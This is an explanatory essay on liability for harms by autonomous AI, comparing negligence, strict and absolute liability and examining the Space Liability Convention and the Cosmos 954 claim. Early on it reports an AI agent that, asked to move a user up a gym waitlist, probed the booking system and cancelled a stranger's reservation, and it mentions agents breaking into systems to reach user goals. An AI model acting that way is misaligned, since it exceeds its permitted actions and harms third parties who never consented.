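# Absolute and fault liability for harms caused by autonomous AI systems

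## What liability rules do and how fault, strict and absolute liability differ

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused to someone else. It belongs mostly to tort law, the branch of private law that lets an injured person sue the injurer for money. Under fault liability, the injurer pays only if it did something wrong, usually by taking too little care. Under strict liability, the injurer pays even if it was careful, though some defences remain. Absolute liability is the strongest form of strict liability and allows few defences or none.

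Treaty-makers and legislators have chosen strict or absolute liability for several dangerous technologies. The Space Liability Convention of 1972 makes a state absolutely liable for damage that its space objects do on the ground, but liable only for fault when they damage another object in orbit. Most countries with nuclear power stations hold the operator liable without proof of fault. Lawmakers again face a choice between fault and stricter liability with autonomous AI systems, which can cause harm that their builders and users did not intend and that reasonable care would sometimes not have prevented.

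### A stranger loses a booking

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as using websites, accounts and software. Tuquero (2026) explains in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that agents often work without supervision. Their users give them internet access and personal information to work with.

Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, described a small accident with an AI agent in Australia. A man named Andrew asked OpenClaw, an agent program running Anthropic's model Claude, to book him a gym class. He was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent tested the booking system, found that it could cancel other people's reservations, and removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew to third. He told the agent to undo the change, but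 it could not. In a message reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent told Andrew that the booking system made no authorisation checks on cancellations.

The person at the top of the list had no contract with Andrew, with OpenClaw's makers or with Anthropic. Weil (2025) argued in *The Case for AI Liability* that markets do little for people in this position. A customer harmed by an AI product can demand compensation or switch to a competitor, but a third party has no such leverage, while the developer and the user keep the benefits.

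The loss was trivial, and an English court would probably not have compensated it in negligence even if somebody had been careless. A negligence claim for economic loss needs a special relationship, in which one side has assumed responsibility to the other, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. It summarises a draft by a panel of lawyers and academics on how English law applies to new technology. To compare the rules, suppose instead that the list belongs to a clinic. The agent cancels a patient's appointment in the same way, the treatment comes three weeks late, and the delay leaves the patient with a lasting injury.

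### The same injury under four rules

If no liability rule applies, the patient bears the loss. English law starts from this position. On the taskforce's view, as HSF Kramer reports it, the person harmed bears the risk of non-deliberate harm unless somebody was negligent, with exceptions for contractual promises and defective products. Legislatures sometimes create the same result on purpose. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online platforms from liability for content they host. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) expected proposals for similar shields for AI companies, but thought one as broad as Section 230 would be a mistake.

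Negligence, the main form of fault liability, is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. The patient has to choose a defendant and prove that this defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and thereby caused a sufficiently foreseeable injury. If the injury is physical, the patient doesn't need to have had a contract with the defendant. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that in US law everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk.

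Four parties might have been careless in the clinic case. Andrew asked an agent to move him up a list and set no limits on how. Anthropic may not have tested the model enough for intrusions into other people's systems. OpenClaw's makers may have failed to require the user's confirmation before an irreversible action. The clinic's software supplier built a system in which anyone could cancel anyone's appointment, and its carelessness is probably the easiest to prove.

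Under fault liability, a defendant who took reasonable care pays nothing, and courts define reasonable care narrowly. Weil gives the example of a driver whose SUV hits a pedestrian. Courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts in AI cases to check whether a company used well-established safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build such a system at all.

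Fault liability can leave a victim with nobody to claim against when everyone involved took reasonable care, which lawyers call a liability gap. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a domestic robot that injures an infant while cleaning. Its makers had followed every applicable standard, it had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests, and nobody knows why it did so now. The Commission doubts that the makers could call the injury unforeseeable, since even a very small risk can be foreseeable and the exact mechanism need not be. But if they took all reasonable precautions, they may have breached no duty, in which case nobody would be liable. The Commission adds that such gaps are neither unique to AI nor always a defect, because people already suffer plenty of harm for which nobody is liable.

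Under strict liability the patient no longer needs to prove carelessness, only that they were injured, that the agent's cancellation caused the injury, and that the rule covers this defendant. US courts apply a rule of this kind to abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. If it covered Anthropic, excellent testing would be no defence. But if the patient had ignored two text messages about the cancelled appointment, a court might reduce the damages for contributory negligence, meaning the victim's own share of the fault. In English law, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, this can reduce a claim but never defeat it. Depending on the country and the statute, a defendant may also rely on a natural disaster, a third party's deliberate act or the victim's consent to the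 risk.

Absolute liability removes most of those defenses but leaves the patient's burden of proof unchanged. Ignoring the text messages would no longer count against the patient unless it came close to deliberate self-harm.

| Rule | What the patient must prove | Defences that remain | Who bears the loss if everyone was careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Nothing would help | None needed | The patient |
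| Negligence | Injury, duty of care, carelessness, causation, foreseeability | Reasonable care; the victim's own fault; an intervening cause | The patient |
| Strict liability | Injury, causation, and that the rule covers the defendant | The victim's own fault; in some systems natural disaster, a third party's deliberate act or consent | The liable party |
| Absolute liability | The same as under strict liability | Few or none, typically only the victim's gross or deliberate fault | The liable party |

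The patient must still prove causation under every rule that provides compensation, which matters a good deal when AI is involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a bank customer whose login details a criminal steals with an AI system's help. The customer may never learn that AI was involved, and a stricter standard doesn't help a victim who cannot tell whom to sue.

### How writers use "strict" and "absolute"

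The terms "strict liability" and "absolute liability" have no settled meaning across legal systems. In Canadian law on regulatory offences, a defendant charged with a "strict liability" offence can avoid conviction by proving due diligence, and only "absolute liability" excludes that defence. The Supreme Court of India, in a 1980s case about a gas leak, used "absolute" to mean that hazardous industries could not rely on the traditional exceptions to strict liability. The Space Liability Convention uses the phrase "absolutely liable" but still relieves a state of liability to the extent that the claimant's gross negligence caused the damage.

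Lawyers often call product liability strict, but the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 requires the victim to show that the product was defective. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe American product liability as a mix of stricter standards and others closer to negligence. The 1987 Act is unlikely to cover AI that is not part of a tangible product, so it might apply to the cleaning robot but probably not to the booking agent.

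Here, "strict" liability means that taking care is no defence, and "absolute" liability means strict liability that also removes most or all of the other defences. A legislature can impose absolute liability and still set a low cap on damages.

### What the payment is for

The most obvious aim of liability is to compensate the patient, who has medical bills and lost wages that somebody should cover. Liability also deters, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, though the strength of that reason depends on the rule. The remaining aim is to spread losses. An injury that would ruin one patient costs very little per person if a company insures against it and passes the premium on to a million customers.

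These aims can favour holding different defendants liable. Andrew could have prevented the accident by giving a narrower instruction, but he may be unable to pay for a lasting injury. Anthropic could pay and raise its prices to cover the cost, but it had no part in his request. The product liability rules that European countries adopted from the 1980s are designed to serve both aims. The Law Commission notes that one purpose of these rules was to place responsibility on the firms in a supply chain best able to reduce harm and insure against it.

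Compensation does not require liability. Public healthcare or the patient's own insurance could pay for treatment, but neither would give a developer any reason to change its product.

### Regulation and criminal law

Regulation mostly acts before harm occurs. Van der Merwe and colleagues distinguish rules that require safety practices in advance, penalties for companies that break those rules, and damages that a court awards once somebody is hurt. A regulator can fine a company that has injured nobody, and the fine ordinarily goes to the state, while damages go to the person who was hurt.

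In criminal law the state prosecutes and must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. Most offences also require a guilty state of mind. The Law Commission gives the hypothetical example of a company whose AI system writes to investors without any employee reading the messages, and learns that false statements increase sales. An offence that requires knowledge or recklessness would be hard to prove against the company. Nobody can prosecute the system itself, because it has no legal personality, the status that lets a person or company hold legal duties and be a party to a case.

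Scholars disagree about how much to rely on liability to control AI risks. Weil thinks it is the best tool for many of the most pressing ones. Regulators need some agreement in advance about how large the risks are, which experts do not have, while a court can wait until an injured plaintiff sues. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. A company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of damages is a weak deterrent against catastrophe. Harms such as election interference rarely produce a plaintiff with a concrete injury, and a final judgment can take years or decades.

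Weil has the stronger argument in the clinic case, because the victim is identifiable, the loss can be measured in money, and no regulator would have thought to write a rule about waiting lists. His argument is much weaker for a harm whose first occurrence is too large for any company to pay for.

Safety regulation also affects liability. Courts treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, and sometimes as conclusive. Compliance helps the defendant but, unless a legislature provides otherwise, does not guarantee that it wins. Under strict liability, a company can owe damages even if it followed every regulation.

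### "Autonomous" systems and the people behind them

Writers use "autonomous" in two senses. The Law Commission uses it to mean that a system can complete objectives with limited or no human input, control or oversight. The taskforce uses it for systems that produce outputs nobody determined or programmed in advance. Autonomy in this second sense is marked by an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and limited control by the user. A traditional factory robot is autonomous only in the first sense, because it runs unattended but its programmers fixed every movement.

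For liability purposes, an autonomous system causes harm when a person sets a goal and the system takes a harmful step that no person chose or approved. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) found dozens of AI breaches in which humans defined the objective and agents improvised the means.

English law would probably treat a developer differently when a criminal orders an agent to empty a bank account than when the agent does so autonomously. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the taskforce's final statement of July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Pinsent Masons quotes their view that a developer or deployer would very likely be liable for a system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. They thought liability for misuse by a bad actor unlikely, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the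 company failed to use a power to stop it.

Since the system cannot be a defendant, the claim has to be brought against someone in the AI supply chain. A developer trains the model, often on data that other firms collected. A fine-tuner trains it further for a narrower job. An application builder adds the software that turns a model into a product, and a host runs it on its computers. A deployer puts someone else's model to use, and a user gives it instructions. One party can hold several of these roles. In the gym accident, Anthropic was the developer, OpenClaw's makers built the application, and Andrew was both deployer and user. The supplier of the booking software was outside the AI supply chain, but a missing check in its software made the accident possible.

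*Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that, according to the final statement, contracts will usually settle who pays among the companies in the chain. These contracts give the patient no claim. On the same account, a careless user and the developer of a narrowly targeted application are both likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, but the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. This is slightly hard to reconcile with the view on autonomous acts. A developer may well foresee that agents will break into systems but not that waiting lists will be involved, and the outcome could depend on how broadly a court describes the "kind" of act. American courts have little case law on general-purpose models either. The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for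 Artificial Intelligence*, a project its council approved in October 2024, aims to draw principles for such cases from existing tort doctrine.

### The other choices in a liability regime

The standard of liability is only one setting. A legislature that wrote a rule for the clinic case would also have to settle these points:

- Who is liable. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* poses the case of a business that builds an agent on an open model in a company's cloud, where the agent then harms another firm. Joint and several liability would let the victim collect the whole loss from any one of the liable parties, who then settle shares among themselves. Channelling would place all liability on one party, so that nobody else in the supply chain could be sued.
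- Which damage counts. A rule limited to death, injury and property damage covers the patient but not the gym-goer, and would miss much of what a software agent can do, such as a ruinous trade.
- Up to what sum. A cap makes the risk easier to insure and leaves the victims with whatever lies above it.
- Who may claim. It might be the injured person alone, or also relatives and employers. Under the Space Liability Convention only states can bring a claim, on behalf of the people who suffered the damage.
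- Who pays if the liable party cannot. An injurer is judgment-proof when the damages exceed its assets and insurance. Legislators can require insurance, or the government can promise indemnification, which means covering damages that the company owes. Where a government pays for harm done by private firms, either as the party directly liable or as guarantor above a set sum, the arrangement is state-backed liability.

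These settings can affect how much the patient collects more than the liability standard does. Suppose the patient's loss is $10 million. Under strict liability with a $1 million cap, the patient collects at most $1 million. Under negligence without a cap, a patient with an even chance of proving carelessness against a defendant who can pay in full collects $5 million on average, before legal costs. If the only careless party is a user with $50,000 in savings and no insurance, the patient collects at most $50,000 from that user under any of the rules.

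## How the Space Liability Convention assigns and settles liability

The Space Liability Convention of 1972 fixes all of these settings for damage caused by a space object. It makes states liable even when private companies built, launched and operated the object, and it does not cap what states owe. By late November 2024, 100 countries had ratified it (Li 2025, *Autonomizing Outer Space*).

An imaginary accident helps show how the articles work together. An American company launches a communications satellite owned by a Norwegian company from New Zealand. Years later the satellite falls out of orbit, and a fragment injures a farmer in Argentina and destroys his barn.

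### States answer for private spaceflight

Under international law, a state is not usually responsible for what its companies do. According to the International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a state is ordinarily responsible only when a breach of an international obligation is attributable to it, for example because its officials committed the breach or it controlled the people who did.

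Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the founding treaty of space law, makes a state responsible for "national activities in outer space" whether a government agency or a private firm carries them out, which removes the need to show attribution. The "appropriate" state must authorise and continually supervise private activities. The article was a Cold War compromise. Li recounts that the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to let companies in. They agreed to admit companies if a state authorised them and took responsibility for them.

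Under Article VII, a state that launches an object, procures its launch or provides the launch territory or facility is liable for damage the object causes to another party to the treaty or its people, on Earth, in the air or in space. The article contains no fault requirement and no procedure for making a claim, and *Outer Space Liability for Damages* notes that it leaves open whether a state would have any defence. The 1972 Convention fills most of these gaps.

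The victim also needs to identify the launching State. Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty gives jurisdiction and control over an object to the state that registered it, and the Registration Convention, opened for signature in 1975, created an international system for recording launches. According to the International Institute of Space Law group, the state of registry is usually the easiest launching State to identify.

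### Which states are launching States

Article I of the Convention (Irish Treaty Series, *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, 1972) defines four kinds of "launching State": one that launches the object, one that procures the launch, one whose territory is used for the launch, and one whose facility is used. In the example, the United States is liable because of the launch and New Zealand because of its territory. If a fourth country owned the launch pad, it would be liable as well. A failed launch still counts as a launch, and the rocket and any component that breaks off count as space objects.

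Whether Norway is a launching State depends on the word "procures", which the drafters never defined. An International Institute of Space Law group reviewed the drafters' working papers, which include a US proposal to cover a state that "actively and substantially participates" in a launch. Japan took this to mean sharing in the decision to launch and in a substantial part of the project, and added that manufacturing a space object or giving technical help with it would not be enough. Later writers have variously applied the word to a state that finances a launch, benefits from one, or has nationals who order one. Norway would be a launching State on the broader readings, but might not be on the Japanese one if its government had only licensed the company.

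Launching States keep that status permanently. If the Norwegian company sells the satellite in orbit to a Kenyan firm, the original launching States stay liable and Kenya does not become a launching State, even though the Kenyan firm now decides where the satellite goes.

Article V makes states that launch an object together jointly and severally liable. If the United States and another state launched an object that caused damage in Argentina, Argentina could claim full compensation from the United States alone. The launching states may agree in advance how to divide the cost, but their agreement cannot reduce what Argentina may claim from any one of them. Many governments pass part of the cost to the operator through licence conditions and insurance.

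### A standard that changes with the place of damage

The farmer's case falls under Article II, which makes a launching State absolutely liable when its space object harms people or property on the ground or an aircraft in flight. Argentina has to prove the damage, show that a space object caused it, and identify a launching State. If the same satellite had struck a Japanese satellite in orbit, Article III would apply, and Japan would have to prove fault by the launching State or by persons for whom that State is responsible.

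Article IV deals with a collision between two spacecraft that harms a third state.

| What suffers the damage | Standard | Article |
|---|---|---|
| People or property on the ground, or an aircraft in flight | Absolute liability | II |
| Another launching State's spacecraft, or people and property aboard it, away from the Earth's surface | Fault | III |
| A third state's people, property or aircraft, after two spacecraft collide and debris falls | Absolute liability, joint and several between the two launching States | IV(1)(a) |
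| A third state's spacecraft, after two others collide | Fault of either launching State, with joint and several liability | IV(1)(b) |

If two States' space objects collide and the debris damages a farm, the farmer's state can claim compensation without proving fault. The two launching States divide that compensation according to their degrees of fault, or equally if they cannot establish those degrees.

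Article III covers people and property on board a space object, so it does not cover an astronaut on a spacewalk. The International Institute of Space Law group thinks the broader Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty would still apply.

Article VI of the Convention provides the only defence to absolute liability, which requires the launching State to prove gross negligence or intentional harm by the claimant's side. The defence is unavailable if the activity that caused the damage broke international law. The Convention makes no exception for cases where a solar storm disabled the satellite or a third party hacked it.

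### From the damage to the award

Article I defines damage as loss of life, personal injury, other impairment of health, and loss of or damage to property. The farmer's injuries and the damage to his barn clearly qualify. It is less certain that his lost income does, because scholars disagree about indirect losses, as Li reports. The working group asks what would happen if an AI error corrupted a satellite's monitoring of a disaster area and people on the ground suffered as a result. The definition seems to be written for more physical accidents.

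Article VII of the Convention excludes a launching State's own nationals, whose claims fall under domestic law. It also excludes foreigners who take part in operating the object, or whom the launching State has invited near a planned launch or recovery area. If Norway counts as a launching State, a Norwegian tourist standing next to the farmer might therefore get nothing under the Convention. Li expects this to happen more often as more countries join in each launch, because the victim's own state is then more likely to be one of the states liable.

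Because only states can claim under the Convention, the farmer needs a government to act for him. Under Article VIII, his state of nationality may claim first. If it does not, the state where the damage occurred may claim, and after it the state where he permanently resides. No state has to claim, and if all of them decline, he has no remedy under the Convention. He could still sue in an American court under American law. Under Article XI, Argentina can claim without waiting for him to sue, but it cannot pursue its claim while a court case over the same damage is under way.

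The claim then follows a timetable:

1. Argentina presents its claim through diplomatic channels, within one year of the accident or of identifying the liable state (Articles IX and X). If it did not know of the damage, the year runs from when it learned of it or reasonably should have. It can revise the sum later, up to a year after the full extent of the damage is known.
2. The states negotiate. If they have not settled a year after Argentina gives notice that its documents are in, either side can demand a Claims Commission (Article XIV).
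3. Each side appoints one member within two months, and together they choose a chair. If they cannot agree within four months, either may ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one within a further two (Article XV). A state cannot block the case by refusing to appoint its member, because the chair can then sit alone (Article XVI).
4. The Commission decides whether compensation is due and how much, normally within a year, and publishes its decision (Articles XVIII and XIX).

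If every step takes its full time, the process takes about three and a half years from accident to award. Article XII requires compensation that restores the victim to the condition that would have existed without the damage, in line with international law and "the principles of justice and equity". Since the Convention sets no limit on compensation, a state could in principle owe billions for one satellite.

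The weak point is enforcement, because under Article XIX the Commission's award binds the parties only if they have agreed that it should. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith, so a launching State can lose before the Commission and still refuse to pay. A state can accept binding awards in advance. Ireland did so when it ratified, in a declaration printed in the Irish Treaty Series, but only towards other states that have accepted the same obligation.

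### Why the drafters split the standard

Damage on the ground was the main concern from the start. Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* traces the Convention to an American proposal of June 1962. An early American draft covered property damage on the earth or in air space, but not in space itself, while a Soviet draft of April 1963 had no such limit. Negotiations took most of a decade, and Hungary acted as go-between for the Soviet Union. The four main issues were whether a claimant should have to prove fault, how to measure compensation, whether to use local courts, and how to keep talks from continuing indefinitely. The UN General Assembly approved the text in November 1971 by 93 votes to none, with four abstentions. Canada, which abstained, later brought the only formal claim up to late 2024, over the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954.

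Li lists several reasons for absolute liability for damage on the ground. Spaceflight was dangerous and poorly understood, the people underneath had not chosen the risk, and the launching States received all the benefit. Those States also held nearly all the information about what had gone wrong, so under a fault rule most claims would have failed for lack of proof.

These reasons are weaker in orbit, where the victim also operates spacecraft and exposes others to the same kind of risk. *Who Is Liable When Things Go Wrong in Outer Space?*, an explainer by the law firm E+H, calls the split a pragmatic compromise, because high speeds, limited control and imperfect information would make strict liability hard to sustain in orbit. That defence is reasonable, but it fits awkwardly with the argument about the ground, because poor information also makes fault hard to prove.

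According to Li, the drafters left "fault" undefined because accidents in orbit seemed unlikely and arguing over a definition could have delayed the whole treaty. The negotiators recognised that a separate agreement on damage in space might become desirable once more people were there, but states have not adopted one.

### Fault without a standard of care

The Convention sets no rules for when operators must move a satellite, which of them must give way, or what warnings they owe each other. Suppose the Norwegian company was warned that its satellite had a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the Japanese one, and chose not to move it to save fuel. A Claims Commission would have no equivalent of the speed limit or centre line that a court can use to judge a driver. Li cites critics who call this a fundamental flaw, since nobody can judge fault without a standard.

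Japan would also carry the burden of proof. The International Institute of Space Law group points out that investigators often cannot fully determine how a collision in orbit happened, and that tracking objects is difficult and expensive.

In *The International Responsibility of States for AI-enabled Space Activities*, Wedenig (2025) agrees that international law has no accepted definition of fault but thinks lawyers can supply one. Wedenig reasons that so many legal systems treat negligence as a form of fault that this amounts to a general principle of law, which international tribunals may apply. A Commission could then ask what a reasonable operator would have done. It would still have to find out what reasonable operators do, and no formal claim had tested Article III by late 2024.

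### Spacecraft run by AI

Software already helps make decisions about avoiding collisions. In 2021, a Starlink satellite and a OneWeb spacecraft came dangerously close, and both companies' automated systems detected the danger (Ormsbee, 2025, *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law*). Bratu observes in *Space Liability* that some deep-space missions will be possible only without human control.

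In *Autonomous Space Objects and International Space Law*, Bratu, Lodder and van der Linden (2021) saw no particular difficulty with damage on the ground. In a passage that Li quotes, they hold that states are absolutely liable for such damage "irrespective of [the space objects'] autonomous capabilities". The Convention's text supports them, because liability under Article II depends on whether a space object caused the damage, regardless of whether a person or a program steered it.

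Li nevertheless thinks the rule may become unfair. On this view, absolute liability was based on the assumptions that launching States controlled their missions and that victims could not find out what went wrong. AI weakens the first assumption, and better public information about spaceflight weakens the second. Li would keep absolute liability only where the AI on board lacked proper certification for use in space. A State that had properly certified the AI would be liable only for fault. Li would keep the present rule until widely accepted certification standards exist.

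Bratu and colleagues have the better case here. A launching State has no control over a dead satellite tumbling out of orbit either, but Article II still makes it pay. The State chose to authorise the launch, while the farmer had no say in it. Li's point about information is also hard to reconcile with Li's own account of fault in orbit, which describes AI decisions as unpredictable and hard to decipher. Argentina would face that difficulty if it had to show that a foreign navigation system was inadequately certified.

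The problem is more serious in orbit. The International Institute of Space Law group gives the hypothetical example of collision-avoidance software that misinterprets sensor data and steers one satellite into another. The fault might lie in how somebody programmed, tested or deployed the software, and not in the conduct of the launching State or anyone for whom it is responsible. Wedenig warns that a State using AI could escape liability for damage in orbit altogether.

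This gap is probably narrower than it sounds. An operator that relies on poorly tested software is itself careless, and if the launching State is responsible for that operator, Article III covers the case. The claim fails when the operator took reasonable care and the only careless party was a foreign software supplier, or when nobody was careless.

Li proposes to address the foreign supplier by widening the definition of "launching State" to include states that procure or control the AI that runs a spacecraft. The definition would also include private companies, which would then owe compensation directly under the treaty. For damage on the ground, this would mostly add defendants, since the victim can already claim in full from any existing launching State. For damage in orbit, it could determine whether the victim has a claim.

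In McGill University's commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, Wedenig argues that developing AI specifically for spacecraft already counts as a national activity in outer space under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, because the developer directs the work at space, even from an office on Earth. He reasons that only the developer's home state can supervise this work, so that state should answer for it. The argument would not obviously cover a general-purpose model that someone else later installs on a satellite.

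The International Institute of Space Law group could not agree on which state should be responsible. One member supported choosing the developer's state, while others favored the state that deploys and controls the spacecraft. The report also describes the view that AI is a component, like a camera or a solar panel, and that building a component is not a space activity. Even if Wedenig is right, responsibility under Article VI requires a breach of an international obligation, and a faulty line of code may not be one. Li adds that a claimant who relies on Article VI gives up the Convention's procedure for presenting claims and fixing compensation.

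Written standards of care would help more. Li proposes standards that classify spacecraft by how far people can control or override the AI, with stricter safety requirements where human control is weakest. After an accident, a Claims Commission would ask whether the system's design, programming or operation departed from those standards, and how well the system coped with unforeseen conditions. Some member states might resist even this, but it requires less of them than Li's other reforms. A Commission could treat published technical standards as evidence of reasonable care without any change to the Convention. Redefining "launching State" would require an amendment, which under Article XXV binds only the states that accept it, so a country with many AI developers could decline.

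## Cosmos 954 and the other claims for damage by space objects

Canada is the only state publicly known to have claimed compensation under the Convention. It did so in 1979, a year after a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union paid about half of what Canada asked. The two governments settled by negotiation, so no Claims Commission has applied the Convention to an accident.

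### A reactor falls on northern Canada

The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954 in September 1977, and within weeks it was behaving abnormally. At 11:53 GMT on 24 January 1978, the satellite re-entered the atmosphere off Canada's west coast and scattered debris over the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The time comes from Canada's Statement of Claim, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, reproduces in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in their legal analysis *After the Fall*, date the crash to 23 January, but 11:53 GMT was already the morning of the 24th in eastern Canada.

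The Soviet government had given no warning. Later that day the Soviet ambassador told Canadian officials that parts of the satellite might have fallen near the Aleutian Islands, that any pollution would be slight, and that the reactor was designed to be completely destroyed on re-entry. He offered to send specialists to help remove the remains. The Canadians replied that they urgently needed answers to their technical questions. The Soviet embassy supplied some of the answers two months later and more after four months. The United States had offered help within minutes of the crash, and Canada had accepted.

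Canadian forces and the Atomic Energy Control Board searched until mid-October, with a break for the spring thaw. All but two of the fragments they recovered were radioactive, some lethally. Schwartz and Berlin put the total weight at 65 kilograms and note that much of the reactor core was still missing when they wrote.

| Phase of the clean-up | Total cost (C$) | Part that Canada claimed (C$) |
|---|---|---|
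| 24 January to 20 April 1978 | 12,048,239.11 | 4,414,348.86 |
| 21 April to 15 October 1978 | 1,921,904.55 | 1,626,825.84 |
| Both | 13,970,143.66 | 6,041,174.70 |

Canada presented its claim on 23 January 1979, a day before the Convention's one-year limit ran out. Schwartz and Berlin's main text dates the claim to 23 March, possibly because Canada revised it. According to the news agency UPI, Canada slightly lowered the amount it claimed in March. The Soviet Union replied in May, the two sides met three times in 1980, and they signed a protocol in Moscow on 2 April 1981.

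The protocol, in the text published by the Government of Canada (1981), has three short articles. The Soviet Union pays C$3 million in "full and final settlement" of all matters connected with the satellite's disintegration. The protocol does not mention the Convention or admit liability. Canada had reserved the right in its claim to ask for more if further damage came to light, and the protocol also appears to end that right.

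UPI reported a payment of $2.55 million against an original claim of $5.13 million. These amounts are almost certainly in US dollars, since both match the official Canadian-dollar figures at an exchange rate of about 85 US cents to the Canadian dollar.

### Whether a clean-up counts as damage

Nobody disputed where the debris came from. One fragment had Cyrillic lettering, and a Soviet representative acknowledged the debris at a UN committee meeting three weeks after the crash. Canada did not have to show that anyone had designed or operated the satellite carelessly. But its claim was hard to fit within the Convention's definition of damage because it included no injuries or damaged buildings. Canada had spent its money searching a vast, thinly populated area.

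Canada argued that the radioactive debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use, and that international law obliged Canada to limit the harm. The legal scholar Peter Haanappel had taken the opposite view in 1978. According to Schwartz and Berlin, he argued that the debris had done no measurable damage to the environment, and that the Convention's definition of damage could not cover the cost of preventing damage that never happened.

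Schwartz and Berlin answered that land is damaged when it becomes less useful to its owners, and that not knowing whether it is safe makes it less useful. They imagined an army on exercise that strays across a border, lays mines, and cannot say where. The neighbouring state sweeps the whole area and finds only a few. They argued that the state should recover the cost of the entire sweep, because nobody could safely use any of the land until the sweep was done. They would allow recovery even if the sweep found no mines.

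They also thought Canada could have recovered purely preventive costs. A householder can recover the cost of putting out a fire in his house, and it would be perverse to deny the same to one who digs a trench and stops the fire before it arrives.

This is the better argument on the facts of Cosmos 954, since some fragments could kill and nobody knew where they lay. It needs a limit, or any state could charge launching States for responding to unfounded fears. Schwartz and Berlin suggest that a state could recover the cost of responding to a clear and imminent threat, but not the annual cost of a standing emergency team. No tribunal has ruled on any of this, so a country that cleans up debris from another reactor could face Haanappel's objection again.

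As a fallback, Canada argued that the satellite's mere entry violated its sovereignty. Schwartz and Berlin thought this argument extremely weak. The precedents on cross-border pollution mostly depend on material harm, and a state that claims under the Convention probably cannot also rely on broader grounds outside it.

### Canada's refusal of Soviet help

A victim can recover only the reasonable costs of limiting a loss, so Canada's refusal of the Soviet specialists could have reduced its compensation if their help would have made the clean-up cheaper. Schwartz and Berlin think Moscow may have believed that Canada was searching partly to learn how the satellite was built. They found no sign that a substantial part of the claimed costs served that purpose, and add that any such costs would have been inadmissible.

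Canada's refusal of Soviet help was probably a weak argument for the Soviet Union. The Convention's only defence requires gross negligence or intent, and choosing American experts over Soviet ones falls well short of either. To argue that the costs were unreasonable, the Soviet Union would have had to show that its own team would have saved money, even though it had taken months to answer questions whose answers would have helped the Canadian team.

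The Soviet reply of May 1979 also described the crash as an "unintentional emergency landing". Schwartz and Berlin read this as a possible appeal to the old rule that protects ships in distress when they shelter in a foreign port. That rule may stop a state from seizing or taxing the ship, but it does not remove liability for damage the ship causes. The rule also exists to save lives and valuable property, whereas the Soviet Union had hoped that Cosmos 954 would burn up.

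### Why Canada claimed C$6 million and accepted three

Canada claimed only its incremental costs, meaning what it spent beyond the wages and equipment it would have paid for anyway. *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989), a note in the Canadian Yearbook of International Law, attributes this to a strict reading of Article XII, the Convention's rule that compensation should restore the victim to the condition it would have been in without the damage. On that reading, the regular wages of the soldiers who searched for uranium were not a loss, because Canada would have paid them even without the search.

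Canada's claim also left out the cost of American help, about $3 million, of which $2 million was incremental. The United States had never made repayment a condition of that help. Canada did not ask for interest on what it had spent either, though Schwartz and Berlin think it could have.

Critics have cited the settlement as evidence that compensation under the Convention is inadequate. The 1989 note calls this "an oversimplification" and says the settlement reflected earlier lump-sum settlements between states, the question of whether to prolong the talks, and politics. A Canadian official told UPI, "This is the best deal we could get".

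From about early 1980, Canada could have demanded a Claims Commission instead of settling. The Commission would have had to decide, without any precedent, whether a clean-up counted as damage, and its award would have been binding only if the Soviet Union had agreed to that in advance. If Canada had a two-in-three chance of winning in full, and then a three-in-four chance of being paid, the claim was worth half its face value, before allowing for delay and legal fees. On guesses like these, C$3 million was a sensible sum to accept.

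The Soviet payment covered less than two-fifths of the extra money that Canada and the United States spent, although the treaty promises full restoration. Canada had to bargain even though liability under the treaty was absolute.

### Incidents that led to no claim

McGill University's *Space Object Liability Beyond the Space Treaties* describes Cosmos 954 as the only known case of one state claiming against another for damage caused by a space object. *From orbit to courtroom*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, likewise found no other case that had triggered the Convention's formal procedure. Several objects have landed in foreign countries since Cosmos 954, but none had led to another publicly known claim by early December 2026.

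Many early incidents did too little harm to be worth a dispute. Schwartz and Berlin cite a Canadian newspaper report of July 1979 that counted at least 45 cases of debris recovered on another country's territory, with a Cuban cow as the only casualty. Students in Havana marched on the American embassy with cattle to demand compensation, but the report mentioned no official claim. Before the American space station Skylab fell that month, NASA's general counsel promised that the United States would pay anyone who could show that Skylab had caused their damage. It came down over the Australian desert, and nobody reported any damage.

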